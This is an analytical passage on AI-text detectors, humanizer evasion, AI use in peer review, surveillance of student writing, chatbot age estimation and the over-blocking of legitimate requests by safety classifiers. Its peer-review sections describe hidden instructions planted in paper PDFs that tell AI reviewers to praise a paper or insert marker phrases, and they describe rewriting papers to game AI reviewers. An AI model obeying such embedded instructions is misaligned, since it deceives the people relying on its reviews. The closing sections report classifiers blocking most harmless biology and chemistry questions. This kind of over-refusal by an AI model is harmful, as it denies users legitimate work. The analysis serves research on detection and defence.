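They also tested GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, as a detector. It still flagged about 70% of the humanized AI versions of the older abstracts, but it also flagged 47% of the untouched originals from 2013–15. With that many false positives, it is no use for catching evaders.

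The rates for polished abstracts, from 38% to 80%, depend heavily on what counts as light editing. The prompt told the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran a smaller test in which they asked GPT-5.5 only to proofread or lightly copy-edit ten passages from 2022. Pangram flagged none of the results (NeurIPS, 2026). Ten passages is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a student who has only spelling and grammar corrected runs much less risk of being flagged than one who asks for a better-sounding paragraph.

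A university can't solve the problem by moving the threshold a little. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6 on the recent abstracts, the share of polished texts that Pangram flagged fell from 85% to 80%, and GPTZero's share barely changed.

The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts from 2023–25 and 2% of the chemistry ones. Karr and colleagues treat the gap partly as a sign that detectors are more likely to flag some kinds of prose. But neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–15. Greater AI use among recent theology authors would explain that pattern at least as well, though the study cannot determine which explanation is right.

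These results concern only abstracts by professional researchers, which are shorter and more formal than student essays. The tests covered one text generator, one humanizer and two detectors. Neither detector was Turnitin, so the results don't show whether its 2025 update works.

### Why honest users can carry more of the risk

Suppose a course allows students to polish their own drafts with AI but forbids them to hand in essays that AI wrote. A student who follows the rule has nothing to hide and submits the polished text unchanged, while one who breaks it has a strong incentive to buy a humanizer. If the Notre Dame rates carried over to essays, a detector would flag 38% to 80% of the permitted work and at most about 4% of the forbidden work.

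Karr and colleagues warn that the two percentages are not the same kind of error rate. A flag on a polished text is a false accusation only where the rules allow polishing, and it is a correct detection under a total ban on AI. Their comparison is about who faces a penalty under a given policy. It is strongest at universities that permit some AI help, because a detector's score can't show how much help a student had.

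In the same data, humanizing recent AI-polished abstracts cut the share that Pangram flagged from 80% to under 4%. A student who uses AI only for permitted polishing therefore has a practical reason to buy software designed for cheating. Someone who writes unaided would gain nothing from it, at least with these detectors. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals before humanizing, but afterward Pangram flagged one and GPTZero flagged four.

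Evasion also changes the balance between target risk and countervailing risk. If a detector catches 90% of raw AI essays and 4% of humanized ones, and half of those who cheat use a humanizer, it catches 47% of AI essays overall. Its benefit has nearly halved, but students who write their own essays face the same false positive rate as before. A detector that was worth using in 2023 may therefore not be worth using later.

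### A limit on every detector

A better detector might catch what Pangram and GPTZero missed, but *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) showed that repeated paraphrasing by another AI model weakened every kind of detector tested. One kind looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. At a false positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked texts it caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. Another kind, which other researchers had proposed as a defence against paraphrasing, compares an essay with a database of everything the model has written. Its accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%. It would also require a company to store its users' conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

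Then they proved a limit that applies to any detector, using two quantities. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of AI texts a detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The admissions officers in the previous section scored about 0.7 on this measure.)

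The other quantity is the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. For any feature that a text either has or lacks, such as a semicolon, the share of AI texts that have it may differ from the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest such difference over all possible features, however complicated. It is 0 if AI and human texts follow the same distribution, and 1 if no text could come from both.

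Being flagged by a particular detector is itself a feature of a text. The share of AI texts it catches, c, therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate, f, by more than TV:

c ≤ f + TV.

Since c also cannot exceed 1, the best possible curve rises in a straight line from TV to 1 and then stays flat. The area under that line gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The inequality for c is more useful to a university. With TV at 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays can catch at most 21% of the AI-written ones, no matter how its makers train it. To catch 90% at that false positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

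Whether the limit matters in practice depends on how large TV is, which nobody can measure directly for whole essays because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models come closer to human writing, but their evidence is thin support for a claim about current systems. They found that larger models had a smaller TV in a toy language and across four sizes of GPT-2, with the vocabulary reduced to five groups of words.

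In the Notre Dame results, Pangram caught 97% of the new AI abstracts for the older papers and flagged none of the human originals. By the same inequality, TV between those two kinds of text was at least about 0.97, so in 2026 raw text from that model was still very far from human writing. The results give no similar bound for the humanized texts. Two detectors failed on them, but a detector trained on that humanizer's output might do much better. Turnitin is relying on this approach, which should become less effective as humanizers improve, because any real reduction in TV lowers the best performance any detector can achieve.

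### More text as a way around the limit

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the inequality but pointed out that it applies to a decision about one sample. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If AI and human text differ at all, the total variation distance between the distributions of n independent AI samples and n independent human samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, also calls the original conclusion too pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of texts.

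Suppose that AI and human texts differ in a single feature, which 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts have, so that TV is 0.2. A judge who looks at one text will be right 60% of the time. With 25 independent texts from one source, a judge who goes by the majority will be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 texts about 98%. In general, to reach an AUROC of a when the distance for one sample is δ, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to

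(1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − a)).

Halving the distance thus quadruples the text required. The samples can also be passages within one document. This helps explain why detectors do better on long texts and why Turnitin does not score English submissions with fewer than 300 words of prose.

This answers the claim that detection is impossible, but it helps a university less than it helps someone hunting bots. A student writes a limited number of essays, and may write some alone and others with AI, so the collection does not come from one source. Sentences in an essay also depend on each other, and so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. (Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples.)

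A more serious problem is that the theorem compares AI with people in general. If 60% of one student's honest essays have the telltale feature, testing more of them will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, as with the clustered flags in the previous section.

### Peer review: from more papers to hidden instructions

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of sequence in scientific publishing. It reviews 230 publications and institutional records, and separates what others had observed at real conferences and journals from what had only worked in experiments.

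The sequence starts with more papers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. It is unclear how much of that growth AI caused, since machine learning was already expanding before ChatGPT. A study of the journal *Organization Science* offers better evidence of AI's role. Submissions there rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and much of the increase consisted of manuscripts that a detector scored as heavily AI-assisted. Other researchers estimated that scientists who adopt AI post 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive. Critics then showed that this method would find such a rise even if AI had no effect, because it dates adoption from an author's first flagged paper, and authors whose output is already growing are more likely to have a paper flagged.

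Overloaded reviewers began to use AI as well. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at four computer-science conferences after ChatGPT's release. Conferences have also adopted AI reviewing officially. The AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its 2026 main track a clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. Reviewers' use of AI is therefore well established. It is reasonable to infer that they use it because of the flood of papers, but confirming this would require studies that track workload and AI use together.

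Once authors expected AI to read their papers, some began writing to influence it. An audit in July 2025 found 18 public preprints with hidden instructions, often in white or microscopic type, for AI reviewers to assess the paper favourably. Experiments have confirmed that such instructions can raise scores, although some models resist them well. Authors may also be able to raise scores without hiding anything. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly rewrote the presentation of papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the evidence. This succeeded in 75% of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.2 points out of ten. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that either kind of manipulation had yet changed a real acceptance decision.

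### Judging style: the NeurIPS audit

Conferences responded with rules and detectors. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, decided to reject papers that made extensive use of AI without disclosing it. NeurIPS went further for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view rather than report experiments. It required people to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The track's organisers then ran the submissions through Pangram.

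Pangram splits a paper into windows, by default of about 250 to 350 words, and flags each window it gives a probability above 0.75 of containing AI text. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. A long window counts as AI even if a model wrote only part of it, so the organisers repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words.

| Window length | Papers scoring 50% or more | Papers scoring 90% or more | Papers scoring 100% |
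|---|---|---|---|
| About 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a fall from 28.2% to 12.7%, but those figures use different cut-offs as well as different windows. With a fixed cut-off, changing the window produces a larger fall for the same papers, from 42.7% to 12.7% at a score of 90% and from 28.2% to 2.2% at a score of 100%.

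The lower figures are not simply more accurate, because a shorter window gives the detector less text to go on and it misses more, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theory would predict. When the organisers tried the 100-word windows on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, three scored below 90% and none reached 100%.

Few of the flagged papers are likely to have been written without AI. Pangram gave none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference a score of 50% or more, and NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. It remains doubtful whether a given score shows that the authors broke the rule. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a 2026 blog post, says Pangram detected the rejected papers as "fully AI-generated", but the organisers say that even a score of 100% means only that AI played a substantive part in many places. *An analysis of AI generated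 content*, an audit of a research workshop by the same method, adds that Pangram measures writing style and cannot directly show how else the authors used AI.

The organisers rejected 178 papers outright, with no ordinary right of appeal. Only 77 of these were rejected on the score alone, which was 90% or more. Another 79 had scores of at least 80% and an author who had submitted several solo papers or already had another rejection. The other 22 had scores of at least 50% and authors who had denied using AI or had not declared it. A further 123 papers could avoid rejection if their authors produced a version history from before and after the AI edits, with an analysis showing that the edits had added no new substance. The organisers expect such records to become the default, so disputes would be about the records instead of writing style, but classroom autotypers already fake records of this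 kind.

### Testing for one behaviour: planted markers at ICML

ICML, a third machine-learning conference, took a different approach in 2026. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, and those under the stricter one had agreed not to use AI at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how the organisers checked. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. Some authors had already used hidden instructions on AI reviewers, and the organisers used the same method to catch reviewers who relied on AI.

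The markers exposed AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that breaking the AI policy could lead to the rejection of reviewers' own submissions, regardless of merit.

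A planted marker is much stronger evidence than a style score because the organisers draw its two phrases at random, so a reviewer's first language or fondness for formal prose doesn't affect which phrases are chosen. A style detector's false positive rate is estimated from past texts and may be wrong for a writer unlike those in the sample. Suppose an honest review contains ten phrases from the marker dictionary. Those ten form 45 of about 14.5 billion possible pairs, so the chance of matching the planted pair is roughly three in a billion. If a model that reads the paper obeys the instruction 80% of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the reviewer used AI by more than 250 million, compared with 90 for a flag from the style detector in the previous section's example.

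Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false flag by coincidence, across all the reviews under the strict policy, at 0.0001. A reviewer could still have noticed the hidden text and quoted it as a complaint, so a person inspected every flagged review. The marker also fits the rule better than a style score does, because the rule banned all AI use in reviewing, and the phrases show that a model had processed the paper and that its words had reached the review. Where reviewers may use AI to polish their prose, style is a poor guide to whether they broke the rule. Wang and colleagues report that, in a collection of more than 50,000 reviews, commercial detectors classified some of the permitted, AI-polished ones as fully AI-generated.

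The method is precise, but its reach is narrow. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in ICML's trials before the submission deadline, and earlier experiments with planted citations had reached 98.6%. But a reviewer can remove the instruction, rewrite the output or give the model only part of the paper. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless users. The markers were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so the 1% figure is a minimum and a poor guide to how many reviewers broke the rule.

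The sanctions also had side effects. Rejecting a paper for one reviewer's conduct punishes any co-authors, who may have done nothing wrong. Committee members had to find replacements for the deleted reviews, and the organisers feared that some reviewers whose own papers they had rejected would stop responding. The organisers had planted markers in every PDF, including those sent to reviewers who were allowed some AI help. ICML took no action against that group, but the stray phrases could have ended up in their reviews too.

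The aftermath of such a sanction is the least observed part of the sequence. Wang and colleagues found many experiments in which people get around a safeguard, but hardly any studies that follow a real conference from a new defence through its participants' response to the next rule. One comparison found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast at journals with AI policies as at those without. This suggests the policies may have had little effect, but the study lacked the adoption dates and earlier trends needed to show what they changed. Evasion is easier to see in education because companies advertise it, whereas reviewers who avoid a planted marker have no reason to tell anyone.

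## Surveillance: safeguards that work by watching people

When either a person or a model could have written a text, an institution needs other evidence to find out which did. A university can record how its students write, and a chatbot company can study how an account behaves or ask for its owner's passport. Such evidence can be much better than a style score, but someone usually has to collect it before there is any suspicion. A student accused in May cannot record herself writing an essay she finished in March, so recording protects honest students only if they do it for every essay.

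### Recording how students write

Turnitin also sells Clarity, an online editor in which students write their assignments. Clarity logs insertions, deletions, copying and pasting, and measures how long the student is active or idle. It records when the student switches to another browser tab, but not what they do there. It also takes periodic snapshots so that the instructor can replay the draft. Turnitin tells students that Clarity is "not a proctoring environment", since nobody watches them live or films them. Students have to write online because the editor freezes if the connection drops.

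Grammarly's Authorship works inside Google Docs and Microsoft Word and starts recording only when the writer switches it on. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, it then collects the text she writes, including what she later deletes, along with pasted passages, the names of the sites they came from, and her prompts to AI tools. GPTZero offers a similar recorder, which its *Writing Replay Anywhere FAQ* describes as private by default.

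| Tool | Who can see the record | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin Clarity | The instructor, once the student submits | The student guide states no period |
| Grammarly Authorship | Anyone to whom the writer gives the link; she can leave out the replay | On her device while she writes; up to 24 hours on Grammarly's servers when she opens a report; 12 months if she shares it, unless she deletes it sooner |
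| GPTZero's replay | The account holder and anyone she gives the link; staff for support, abuse investigations and legal duties | 30 days for people who have not signed in |

A record of this kind could have helped Orion Newby, the Adelphi student, who had to answer one detector's score with the scores of two others. A replay can show sentences appearing, changing and disappearing over several days. In the previous example of a flagged essay, the probability that the student had used AI was 48%. Suppose that 90% of honest students have a messy writing history like this, and that 15% of students who used AI manage to fake one (both figures are invented). A messy history then lowers the probability to about 13%. If better autotypers let 60% of students who used AI fake one, it lowers the probability only to 38%, so honest students would still have to record everything but get weaker evidence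 of their innocence.

The tools also make mistakes. Grammarly says that Authorship can miss very fast typing and pastes from some sources. If a student continues an essay on another computer, the tool labels everything she wrote on the first one "Unknown". In *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, Anna Mills describes trying a test version on a paragraph she had written, asked ChatGPT to edit, and pasted back. The report labeled it "AI generated". Grammarly now has a separate category for text that a writer typed and then rephrased with Grammarly's AI, but its guide mentions none for text edited in ChatGPT.

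Typing rhythm might reveal more than a list of pastes, because people composing a text tend to slow down at difficult points, while people copying one type more evenly. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) found that the correlation between the complexity of the text and the pause between keystrokes was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. A classifier using seven keystroke features reached an AUROC of 0.83 on data from 4,971 writers. That is better than the admissions officers' 0.7 at judging essays, but too weak to prove that anyone copied. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest writers would catch only about 16% of copied texts. The classifier might also flag a student who types up her own handwritten draft, since she is copying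 too. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, presents the method as a less invasive alternative to surveillance.

Some universities let students choose whether to record their writing. The University of Westminster does not use AI detectors, because of their limits in accuracy and fairness, and instead offers students Grammarly's tool to demonstrate authorship. This demands much less of students than compulsory recording, but it may not stay voluntary in practice. Once most honest students can produce a replay, a student without one begins to look suspicious, even if the rules don't require one. A commentary from the International Center for Academic Integrity welcomed easier misconduct cases but expected that staff might eventually get access to the recordings themselves, "when transparency becomes surveillance".

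### What recording does to students

*I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) surveyed students in an introductory programming course at a large American university. All students had to install Provena, which records keystrokes and lets an instructor replay how a program developed. A tenth of each homework grade depended on whether the logs arrived. Of 158 students, 73 gave usable answers.

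| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I would be happy to keep using it, if it had no bugs | 70% |
| It made grading fairer | 67% |
| It might misread my normal coding habits as suspicious | 50% |
| I felt pressure from the recording | 22% |
| I often thought about the monitoring | 18% |
| It made me less willing to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

Most of these students accepted the recording, and some welcomed it. One wrote, "if I ever got accused of cheating I could prove I didn't". They worried more about a wrong accusation than about being watched, although one of the two instructors said that neither of them used Provena to accuse anyone that term. Students would probably worry more in a course where a flag could lead to a hearing. The students who chose to answer may have liked the tool more than the others did, and Price, who designed it, was one of the researchers.

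The 14% are a small group, but they matter because beginners learn to program by trying things that don't work. One student "felt like I needed to be right the first time", and another was afraid to combine commands at random to see what would happen. Tran and colleagues had no unrecorded class for comparison, so they could not tell whether anyone learned less.

Students also reacted to what they imagined the tool was doing. Some thought it only counted keystrokes, so they pressed the space bar to raise the count. Tran and colleagues suggest that instructors explain what Provena records and that messy work is normal, but keep the detection rules secret so that cheaters can't plan around them. The explanation would reassure many students, but the secrecy would leave an accused student unable to challenge the rule that flagged her.

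The earlier surveys that Tran and colleagues summarise also found mixed reactions. Most students in another programming course viewed keystroke logging positively, though a small share found it invasive. Its main harm was anxiety. Researchers then let students delete parts of their history and check their own files for signs of plagiarism. Few students deleted anything, and their reported comfort hardly changed. The check flagged nearly every file because students had pasted in the starter code for their assignments. Students were more critical of online exam monitoring, and most in one survey considered the tracking of their gaze, mouse and browsing unnecessary and distracting.

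There is less evidence on how being watched affects prose. In *IRIS* (2026), a small study of software that shows writers their own document histories, two participants became self-conscious. One wrote more slowly, and the other felt the presence of an "observer", even though the software was meant to help them reflect and nobody was checking for cheating. UCLA tried Clarity for two terms in 2026 and says on its *Turnitin Clarity* page that it will publish its findings there.

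### Southampton and the second use of student essays

A company that collects essays to check them for cheating may find other uses for them. In July 2026 Turnitin was about to introduce new licence terms on processing student submissions with AI. British university bodies intervened the day before the change was due, and Turnitin paused it. Turnitin later promised no changes during the 2026–27 academic year, according to *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026), a notice to staff at the University of Sussex.

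The University of Southampton decided to leave Turnitin anyway. Its announcement, *Turnitin* (2026), said the new terms would have let the company train AI services on student submissions, and that the company still intended to revisit those terms the following year. Southampton will not renew its contract after 2026–27, and told staff not to use Turnitin for courses starting on or after 14 September 2026.

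Southampton was objecting to a planned permission, and did not accuse Turnitin in its announcement of having already trained AI on its students' work. Turnitin denied using student work to train Clarity, which includes an AI assistant. But a spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the company may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools (*Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI*, 2026). Modern detectors are trained classifiers, so improving one with student essays could well mean training it on them. Turnitin's existing licence gives it perpetual, irrevocable rights to use papers from outside the European Union to provide and improve its services. For papers from the EU, its terms limit processing to what a public task requires.

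Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London pointed out that a university that leaves a shared essay collection and relies on its own software can't easily tell when a student has copied from a friend at another university. The shared check works because many universities contribute their students' essays, which also makes the collection attractive for training. Lancaster suggested that a group of universities could build a shared system and control the data themselves.

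### Age checks for chatbots

Chatbot companies face a similar problem with age, because users can enter a false birth date. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate whether ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) justifies this with research showing that teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, risk perception and susceptibility to peers. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, it restricts violent content, romantic or sexual role play, depictions of self-harm and material that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also applies these restrictions when the estimate is uncertain.

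OpenAI's estimate of a user's age draws on the general topics of her conversations, the times of day she is active and how long she has had her account, according to the company's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The estimate can override the birth date she gave. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions for teenagers, or prove her age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and does not share them with OpenAI, but OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age estimate.

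The system makes both kinds of error. The Wall Street Journal reported that it mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and The Decoder, summarising the report in March 2026, put the number of underage users at around 100 million a week. On those figures, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, including one who threatened to cancel rather than send a selfie. These complaints show that some people object, but not how many adults leave, submit to the age check or put up with the restrictions.

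OpenAI can catch more of those minors by lowering the threshold, but it will then misjudge more adults. Suppose the service also has 700 million adult users and mistakes 3% of them for minors (invented figures). Those 21 million adults must accept the restrictions or prove their age. If one in ten sends an identity document to correct the error, Persona handles 2.1 million documents that could leak and that a correct estimate would have made unnecessary.

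In Italy, where the law requires an age check, users cannot avoid it by staying in the teenage version. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that OpenAI deactivates accounts that miss the deadline. Their owners can regain access through a check by another company, Stripe, but this does not change their age status. An adult who also wants the teenage restrictions removed must go through Persona too, and so gives personal data to two companies to prove their age.

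More places are introducing such rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced by US state legislators in 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. The second option needs no data about anyone, but adults lose whatever the protections block. Defenders of age checks can fairly argue that these are the real alternatives, since a company that doesn't know its users' ages has to treat them all as adults or all as children.

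### The Discord leak

In 2025 hackers broke into a customer-service company that worked for the chat platform Discord and tried to extort a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The hackers also accessed names, email addresses, messages to support staff and some billing details. They claimed to have taken more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

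The contractor had the documents because it used them to review appeals about users' ages. The people exposed had therefore sent them to contest or settle a decision about their age, and some were presumably adults whom an earlier check had misjudged. Correcting that mistake, which can take only a few minutes, exposed those adults to the worse and irreversible harm of having a passport photograph stolen.

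Discord tried the identity-verification company Persona for less than a month in early 2026. Discord said that vendors would delete identity documents quickly, in most cases immediately, but an archived help page told British users in the trial that Persona could keep their information for up to seven days. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reports that researchers then found nearly 2,500 Persona files openly accessible online. The files described 269 kinds of check, including comparisons of faces with watchlists and searches for bad press. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were interface code already present on users' devices, and that clients choose which checks they need. The episode is weak evidence of a leak, but it is better evidence of how much else an identity company can do with a person's face and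 name.

### Monitoring conversations

ChatGPT's age estimate already involves monitoring conversations, because it uses the topics people discuss. A user who objects can stop this by verifying her age with Persona, if the option is available for her account. But she then has to submit a selfie or a document to avoid having her behaviour analysed, so she loses some privacy either way.

OpenAI also watches for signs of acute distress in teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and parents who have set up parental controls can receive a notification. The controls do not let parents read the conversations. In a hypothetical example, one teenager in 1,000 is in acute distress, and the system detects 80% of such cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other teenagers. Only about one alert in seven would be right, because so few teenagers are in acute distress.

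A safeguard that is usually wrong would be indefensible as a basis for cheating accusations, but it may be acceptable for alerts about distress, because an unnecessary conversation with a parent usually does little damage and a missed crisis can be fatal. Wiener's rule can support such a safeguard because it weighs harms by their seriousness. The calculation changes for a teenager whose distress is about a parent. She may also stop confiding in the chatbot if she knows about the alerts, so the system would detect fewer crises.

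Companies also check users to decide who gets stronger or less restricted features. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, with access depending on the age estimate. According to The Decoder, the company's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and by March the company had postponed the launch indefinitely. Security researchers may also have to identify themselves to use functions that safety classifiers block for others. In these cases users get something in return for their data, but people who lack accepted documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous get the weaker version.

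### Designs that collect less

The amount of data a thief can steal depends on how long a company keeps it. If 2,000 people a day send an identity document and the company deletes each one after seven days, it holds about 14,000 at any moment. If it keeps them for a year, it holds 730,000. If it deletes them after an hour, it holds fewer than 100 on average. Short retention does not protect people from an intruder who stays in the system and copies documents as they arrive. Users also usually cannot check whether the company deletes anything.

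New York has made some of these precautions law. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that the state's chatbot act, in force from 1 January 2027, requires providers to offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require a government document, and to delete age data after verification. *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026) describes a separate scheme in California, in which the operating system passes on the age range that the account holder entered. This reveals very little about the user, but a child with her own device can enter a false age.

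Another option is to do the check on the user's own device. Discord says that its face scans never leave the phone. Grammarly keeps a student's writing history on her computer until she asks for a report. A student who is never accused doesn't have to send her drafts to anyone, which removes much of the objection to routine recording.

A zero-knowledge proof can go further, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An authority that already knows a person's birth date, such as a licensing office, signs a digital credential containing the date and stores it on her phone. The phone computes a proof that the signed date is at least 18 years ago. The chatbot company can check the proof without learning the date, her name or the document number. If the phone makes a fresh proof each time, companies can't use the proofs to link her visits to different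 services. But she still needs a credential from an authority, and a teenager can borrow an adult's phone.

All of these designs still need an appeals process, because a face scan on the phone will misjudge some adults, and people without a credential need another way to prove their age. If the company asks them to send a photo of their passport to a support team, the people the private check failed will have the least privacy, as they did at Discord. Appeals need the same limits on data collection and retention as the check.

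## Blocked legitimate use: safety classifiers around AI models

A chatbot company that knows little about its users can still check their requests. Safety classifiers look for requests that might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Like essay detectors, they have false positives. Researchers call the blocking of harmless requests over-refusal.

Early tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest (2023), checked whether chatbots would refuse innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Such refusals are now a smaller problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Separate classifiers around the model block more legitimate use, and can block much of a field such as biology.

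### How a classifier blocks a request

When a user sends a request, a classifier estimates how likely it is to be harmful. It may also check the answer as the model writes it, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous reply. If the estimated risk reaches a set threshold, the system refuses or hands the request to a weaker model, known as a fallback.

Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so Anthropic checks for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then examines what the probe passes on, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange.

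According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's own words, so a document the user has not read can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, at which point the original request may trigger another fallback.

### The threshold rule

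Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fp the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the company blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_fp, because a block does damage only when the request was harmless. If the company allows it, the expected cost is p · C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_fp,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

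If allowing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the company should block any request with at least a 1 in 10,001 chance (about 0.01%) of being harmful. Of the requests exactly at that threshold, 10,000 of every 10,001 are harmless.

Suppose a wrong block costs $1, a miss costs $10,000, and a million requests each have a 0.02% chance of being harmful. About 200 of them are harmful. Blocking all one million requests prevents $2 million of harm and costs $999,800, so it is worthwhile even though 99.98% of the blocked requests are harmless. But the $999,800 is still a loss, and it falls on people who did nothing wrong. The potential victims who benefit will never know about it.

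The result also depends on numbers that are very hard to estimate. If the true probability is 0.005% (1 in 20,000), blocking the same million requests prevents only $500,000 of harm and costs about twice that. A company that has seen few or no real attacks can't easily tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the cost of a catastrophe is even more uncertain.

C_miss should include only the extra harm that the model makes possible. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, a miss adds little harm. A fallback makes C_fp smaller because the user still gets an answer. If a fallback harms the user a fifth as much as a refusal and C_miss stays the same, the threshold drops from 0.01% to 0.002%, so a company that makes its blocks less harmful to users has a reason to block more requests.

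### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about what content to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of an early version on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the Claude.ai website. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrong blocks could be lower.

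*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four designs, including the older one with separate classifiers for requests and answers. The best design, which used a lightweight probe as its first stage, refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that reads every full exchange.

These rates are very low, but according to Anthropic, the classifiers had long blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons. In June 2026 the company greatly expanded their coverage.

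### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure providers.

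Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that the system blocked about one request in 400.

An average over all users also doesn't show how much the block rate varied among them. A pseudonymous tester tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*.

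| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
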